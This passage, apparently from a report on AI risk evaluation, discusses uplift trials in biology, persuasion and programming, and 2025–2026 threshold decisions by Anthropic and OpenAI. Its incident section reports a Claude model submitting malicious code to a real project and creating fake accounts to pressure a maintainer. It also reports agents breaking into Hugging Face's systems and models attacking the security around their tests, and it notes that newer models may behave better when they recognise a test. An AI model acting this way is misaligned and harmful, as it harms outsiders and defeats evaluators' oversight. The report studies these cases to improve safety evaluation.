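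Such a projection works better for an average than for any one task. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the smooth overall trend is better understood through performance on individual tasks. A given task tends to need a fairly definite number of tokens, so success on it rises over a narrow range of budgets. A developer worried about one kind of attack could therefore see no successes at one budget and frequent successes at a few times that budget. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a margin wide enough for one generation may be too narrow for the next.

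The remaining option is to test again when tools change or budgets grow, but developers may not have time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a standard evaluation, and it says its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes evaluations becoming longer and more expensive while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. The institute responded with a program that ends a test early once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money but can't show what an untried method would have achieved.

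Developers also don't control or even know about most of the tools other people connect to their models. If a company runs its model on its own computers, it can respond to a worrying new result by restricting access. Once it has published the weights, software owners can still repair their systems in response to a retest, but the company cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

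## Trials with people: whether test scores predict help towards harm

Testers usually know how to prompt a model and can recognise a right answer, but a novice planning harm may not be able to do either. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which they give a model to only some of the participants and compare what the two groups achieve. Several companies word their thresholds in terms of uplift, so these trials come closer to what the thresholds describe than any test of a model alone.

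### How a trial measures uplift

Suppose researchers want to know whether the bug-finding model would help a beginner steal a clinic's records. They build a practice network, recruit 60 people with no hacking experience and split them at random into two groups of 30. One group has the internet and the model, and the other has only the internet. After a week, nine people in the first group have reached the records and three in the second. The researchers can report this as:

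- a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%, or 20 percentage points
- a risk ratio of 30 ÷ 10 = 3
- an odds ratio of (9 ÷ 21) ÷ (3 ÷ 27) = 3.9, which compares successes with failures in each group

Reading the odds ratio as "3.9 times as likely to succeed" overstates the effect. The result is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.9 to 10, so the model might make no difference or might make success ten times as likely.

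A trial's result depends on its design as well as on the model. Hospital IT staff would need less help than beginners. The baseline depends on what the control group may use, and because search engines now show AI-written answers, researchers have to block these to keep that group free of AI. Scoring a written plan for the theft would be cheaper than building a network, but a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Scorers shouldn't know which group a participant belongs to, but participants always know, and those without the model may try less hard.

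### Virology on paper

The best-known written test of hazardous biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which need images, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

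The test is hard even for experts, who averaged 22% on the version Zhang and colleagues used. Each question in that version listed four to ten statements, and test-takers had to pick out every true one. Flipping a coin for each statement would get 6% of the four-statement questions right and almost none of the ten-statement questions.

Götting and colleagues compared a model working alone with an expert working alone. The model did better, which is good evidence that it knows things a novice doesn't. A novice would still have to ask for that knowledge, recognise a wrong answer and use a right one, and the comparison didn't test any of these steps.

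### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Anthropic ran novice trials in 2025 as part of its assessments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The trials showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which Zhang and colleagues describe as one factor in the company's decision to put Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people. Samples that small can reveal a very large effect but give only a rough idea of its size.

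Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, ran a larger computer-based trial. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The published summary's figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI as without.

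On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, scored 22%. Only ten novices answered the written questions, so the results depend heavily on how those ten people worked.

The research organisation Active Site ran the laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks.

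| Trial and outcome | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues: a typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | – | – | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

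Assuming a starting accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratios convert to risk ratios of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, a range that barely overlaps with the estimate for a typical laboratory task. Both trials used models from about mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the gap is probably due to differences in the tasks and participants.

The laboratory result doesn't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results for partial progress are more informative. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher success rate, and 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. This fits the arithmetic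 of multi-step tasks, where people or models can improve at most steps before many of them finish the whole task.

### Why the written and practical results differ

A novice can get full marks on a test by copying a model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the procedure themselves. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they often needed to see a technique performed. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's confidence in the models fell, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

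Novices also have trouble spotting mistakes. In one task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the others but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences. An expert might have caught the errors. When experts write test questions in technical language, they have also already identified what to ask, which a novice would have to work out.

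Poor use of the models might explain part of the shortfall, although participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found clearer signs that novices get less out of models than the models can achieve alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. The novices beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, 28% to 21%, but a few had found some of the questions online.

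In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a virology design problem, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the advantage from AI disappeared. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. This would make sense if much of the uplift on written tasks comes from the models finding information. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well once they had a passage to read. The evidence from the virology task is weak, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

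Neither trial measured whether a novice could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, and their participants did each task separately rather than as part of one project. For models of that generation, a model's high score on the virology test was good evidence that novices using it would do better on the same kind of test, but weak evidence that they would finish the laboratory work. Because only one generation was tested, nobody can say how much more a higher-scoring model would help.

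### Persuading people who agreed to talk

In most persuasion trials, the model tries to persuade people itself, so researchers compare it with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

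| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' pace, about 50 words per reply and a minute and a half between messages. Under these limits, it tied with debaters who had trained against it for eight hours. At full speed, it wrote about 290 words almost instantly and made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. The AI's lead over experts therefore depended on its reply length and speed, which a chat platform could change.

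Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use, assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36.

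The covert chatbot was likely weak because it had few chances to argue, since it had to wait for the subject to come up. Its early arguments also had weeks to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the weakness. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave 1,500 people the same chatbot with different labels and found that disclosing its persuasive intent reduced its effect, so hiding the intent should have helped the covert chatbot.

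### Whether persuasion is one capability

Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as showing that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information do less to prompt political action. They did find a large effect on one kind of behaviour, giving to charity. Participants who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than those who talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

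*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) also found different effects on belief and behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could move belief in either direction, but when participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what they wrote and arguments for it had little.

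The political scientist Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction matters for Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns harmful manipulation. It is hard to apply in these trials because participants mostly could not tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

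An analyst should therefore avoid a single entry for "persuasion". A record such as "moves stated opinion by 13 points in a 14-minute conversation that the person agreed to have" describes the hazard more precisely and allows separate entries for covert influence, action and deception. However, these trials don't show that models have a separate skill for each. Researchers mostly changed the setting or the outcome, and the results could differ because people are easier to move in some settings. Testing whether the skills are separate would require comparing many models in every setting to see whether the same ones always came out ahead. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models using 19,145 participants and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but it used only survey experiments.

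In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the persuasiveness models show in studies has not carried over to the world. It is hard to get people to sit through a persuasive conversation, which would explain this. The lack of observed persuasion is weaker evidence about covert campaigns, because their organisers try not to be noticed.

### Experienced programmers who slowed down

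In software, an early trial pointed the opposite way from the benchmarks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real jobs in software projects they knew well. For each job, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers then calculated

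S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), so a job that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Company surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds them up could be wrong by a similar amount.

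Models scored highly on programming benchmarks at the time, but those tasks are mostly self-contained and graded automatically. The trial's projects averaged over a million lines of code, and human reviewers held the work to high standards. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had less to gain from the tools than a beginner would. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the same tools would have helped a novice attacker.

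In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

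As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it. This makes it difficult to use frameworks that measure uplift against the tools of 2021 or 2023, because the comparison requires some participants to use only those tools.

Trials can avoid this problem by comparing models with each other. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures only the newer model's gain over the older one, so it can't replace a comparison with a fixed baseline year.

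Another way is to study a whole organisation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR had no control group, so it only tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

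Benchmarks and practical work still diverge for the newest models. When Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its own office, none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index, as Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### What trials cost and whom they represent

Unlike a test of the model, an uplift trial takes into account whether people ask the right questions, notice errors and can act on the advice, and how much they could have done without the model. But trials need many participants and a lot of their time. Active Site's participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and nine of them completed the core tasks. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, or more than four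 times as many participants as Active Site had.

Developers release models faster than anyone can run such trials. OpenAI released GPT-5 while Active Site's trial was under way. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They caution against treating the figures as a worst-case estimate, because both models and people's skill in using them are improving.

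The participants may also differ from the people a threat model describes. Active Site recruited mostly undergraduates around Boston, half of them from biology-related fields. The rules barred them from asking anyone for help or studying the tasks at home. An attacker could do both, might work with others and might care much more about succeeding. A trial's average can also hide an important effect on a few people. If one unusually persistent novice in a hundred goes from failing to succeeding, the average success rate rises by one percentage point, which is too little to detect even with 320 people per group.

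Developers could still use trials to check how well their faster tests predict practical success. They could run written tests on every model and repeat the same practical trial every year or two to learn how much extra practical success tends to follow a given rise in the test score. Scoring each step of the work would make the trials more informative without adding participants.

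## Threshold decisions and incidents, 2025 to 2026

A company usually has to decide whether a new model has crossed a threshold before anyone can finish a trial that might settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI made several of these decisions in public between May 2025 and September 2026.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, including acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's own uplift trial gave further evidence of greater capability. Claude Sonnet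 4 improved less, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for that model.

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model lacked the dangerous capability, though it had not concluded that the model had it. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards when a model reaches a threshold and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had introduced this approach in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was at a safe distance from each threshold.

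The new safeguards included programs that checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only material on biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them, and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

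The decision drew questions about its basis. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe bioweapon risk. Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether biorisk evaluations measure the danger at all. More than nine months after the release, Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

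### OpenAI's forecast for biology

In June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold, while current models such as o3 remained below it. OpenAI prepared safeguards in advance because it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It trained models to give the public general explanations of sensitive laboratory work without the detailed steps, and it monitored its products for suspicious requests. It also conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

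Acting early makes sense when safeguards take months to build, and it let OpenAI try them on models that did not yet need them. The forecast was harder to confirm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* still described the model's High classification in biology as precautionary. OpenAI had given Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the results with "indicative thresholds" based on human experts' performance.

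| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. Whether it was above the threshold on the test of hands-on knowledge depends on how the company treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had refused or only partly answered. The resulting score of 54 is an upper bound on what the model knows, which is useful for a cautious decision, but the best estimate would lie between 38 and 54. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that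 Astra passed, because models may have reached the top of what those tests can measure. It adds that laboratory trials with people might change its conclusion.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Both companies apply the same general rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Some of the company's tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model is above it.

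An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon, and every model that could do so would pass their test. If 30% of harmless models would also pass, a failure reduces the chance to zero and a pass raises it to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%. A few years later, models know more biology, and 90% of harmless ones would pass. A pass now raises the chance only from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 22%. The evaluators learn almost nothing from it, and they can no longer rule out the danger as they could when most harmless models failed.

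The claim that a model can help a novice make a weapon is about the model and its users, but the claim that evaluators "cannot rule out" such help is also about the evaluators, as in Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth. A better test might let them withdraw that claim, but evaluators who make little effort may also see a model fail and report that they have ruled out the danger. Because OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds on capability, it has to decide how much failure is enough to rule out a danger.

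Adding safeguards when testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability is sensible if the testers work hard, because unnecessary protection against bioweapons does far less harm than an attack. A "cannot rule out" finding is less useful to an analyst compiling a list of hazards, because it shows that a danger deserves attention but not what the model can do.

In biology, doubt had been enough for Anthropic to apply the next level of safeguards, but it handled a similar doubt about AI research differently. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research work, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It did not want to rely on those judgements alone, so it took one of the extra measures, publishing a report on the risk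 that the model would sabotage its work. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### Why Anthropic recast its thresholds

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In what it calls the "zone of ambiguity", models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes don't show that it is high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

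Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with measurement. It argues in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, particularly those for protecting a model's weights against the most capable states. It had also come to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid".

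Karnofsky also supported the change because the old policy put pressure on judgements about capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, but his admission is more credible because it reflects poorly on his employer. When the evidence is ambiguous, the consequences of crossing a threshold can influence the judgement of whether a model has crossed it.

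A developer can also stop treating a capability as the same kind of hazard when it changes its mind about the harm that could follow. Anthropic's first policy treated an early form of autonomous replication as grounds for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had described, required ASL-3 safeguards.

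Williams and Freund assess Anthropic's new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They were rather negative at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They believe this makes the company more likely to release a model whose risks are too high. They became more positive after studying the policy. They accept that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a threshold had been crossed, and they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They also value the regular Risk Reports that the new policy requires, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

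The new policy should make it easier for Anthropic to admit doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, since less depends on the answer. It also weakens the link between doubt and action that had put Opus 4 under ASL-3. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, for example, Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk, but not to making the strong safety argument it recommends to the industry.

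Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, which it had just described as increasingly hard to rule out. Anthropic removed cyber operations too, without giving a reason. The old policy had listed them only as a capability under "active assessment".

### Claude Mythos Preview and the origin of cyber skill

In its next major decision, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It announced that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. None of the thresholds in version 3.0 covered cyber attacks, so the restriction did not result from crossing one. The decision is a fairly pure example of capability-first identification, because Anthropic saw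 what the model could do and then asked who might misuse it.

Anthropic also said that it had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can't foresee the hazard by checking its training plans for hacking, and has to test every model that becomes much better at programming.

Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro gives Anthropic's account some support, because most of that model's gain in exploit writing remained after Moonshot removed security material from its later training. But Moonshot had found that material in its general training data and practice tasks, so a developer can truthfully say it did not set out to teach hacking even when its model learned partly from hacking material. Anthropic could distinguish between the two explanations for Mythos Preview by running a similar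 removal experiment. Without one, its account is plausible but remains the developer's interpretation of its own training.

### Astra, from doubt to finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the past few days. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

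In the second announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". It released the model two days later, but at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Between the two dates, OpenAI collected evidence of actual successes. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it had memorized. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

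The most direct evidence came from long attempts to attack real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 assisting agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

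A success of this kind is stronger evidence than any number of high scores on proxy tests, but the threshold requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide what counts as "many" and "hardened". The security company Irregular, which tested Astra independently, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI records that Irregular saw none against fully hardened targets. The set-ups may account for some of the difference between Irregular's results and those of OpenAI's experts, since Irregular's tests had no public internet access and OpenAI's experts allowed the model to use the web. The finding that Astra is Critical is better supported than the August statement, but it still depends partly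 on how the threshold's wording is interpreted.

Astra's results in other fields also bear on whether cyber skill is a by-product of general progress. On an internal test of breaking out of restricted software, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. In biology, the organisation SecureBio found that Astra set a record on its virology test but scored slightly below Sol on a second test (65.9% against 66.5%) and clearly below it on a third (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra also remained below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. These tests have different scales, so their gains can't be compared exactly, but the results don't show all dangerous skills rising together.

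### An attack that no user requested

The decisions about Astra and Mythos Preview mostly concerned what people might do with a model. But in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 act maliciously on its own initiative. During a cyber test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI describes the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says that no harm resulted.

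The model needed to be able to write the code and run a campaign of deception. A capability list with an entry for cyber offence would have covered at least the code-writing. But these capabilities explain only why the attack was possible, and asking which criminals might use the model would not have explained why it happened.

The test provided the affordances by giving the model internet access and turning off its cyber safeguards. Evaluators often choose such conditions to see a model's full ability, but here the conditions let the model reach an outsider's project. Disconnecting the model from the internet would have prevented the attack without making the model less skilled.

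AISI's later experiments are the best evidence about propensity. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm is unlikely to explain its behavior. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests.

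OpenAI had a comparable incident, in which agents taking a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving very hard tasks. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. If capability alone determined the danger, Astra should have tried it more often than Sol. The results don't prove that Astra is safe, and OpenAI later added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The company also changed the affordance by using a version of the benchmark that stays offline.

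For both incidents, it would have been better to start by asking what the model might do, unprompted, with the access it was about to receive. Shevlane and colleagues similarly advise testing for propensity, but their advice is harder to apply to the tests themselves, because evaluators have to choose the tools and access before they know how the model tends to behave.

### Harms without a new capability

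On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. No court had ruled on the allegations when the states filed them.

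If the allegations are true, it is hard to name the capability an analyst should have noticed. Agreeing with someone who believes strangers are following him takes little skill, so a weaker chatbot could do it just as well. More capable models might increase the harm, for example by remembering earlier conversations or arguing more persuasively, but the harm depends at least as much on the model's tendency to go along with users, who those users are, and how long they talk.

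The companies' thresholds would probably not have caught such harms either. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed a few hundred people in separate conversations could fall outside that definition, because no single incident would be large enough. An analyst who started with the people affected might have asked what a chatbot should do when a teenager who talks to it every night becomes more isolated.

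OpenAI does test for problems of this kind, but it treats them as behaviour to improve and sets no capability threshold for them. It tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. It also tested responses to teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers. So a model can reach the Critical threshold in one field while becoming safer, by its developer's measure, in another. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use.

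### What the record leaves out

The threshold decisions all come from two companies, which also wrote most of the accounts. They published only some of the evidence, withholding details such as the names of the products that Astra broke into. Irregular and SecureBio provide a partial check, though OpenAI reported their results in its own document. The lawsuits give the opposing side's account, but plaintiffs also select the facts that help their case.

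Outcomes are weak evidence of whether the decisions were right. If nobody uses Claude Opus 4 to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help. Decisions that a model was below a threshold are even harder to assess, because companies have less reason to describe a near miss, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

Incidents also enter the record only if someone detects them. AISI and OpenAI found their models' attacks in tests that people were supervising or could reconstruct. A hazard nobody thought to monitor would leave no comparable report, so these cases can't show what share of hazards capability-first identification finds. To estimate that share, analysts would have to record the hazards each method predicts before a model's release, then compare them with the harms reported over the following years.
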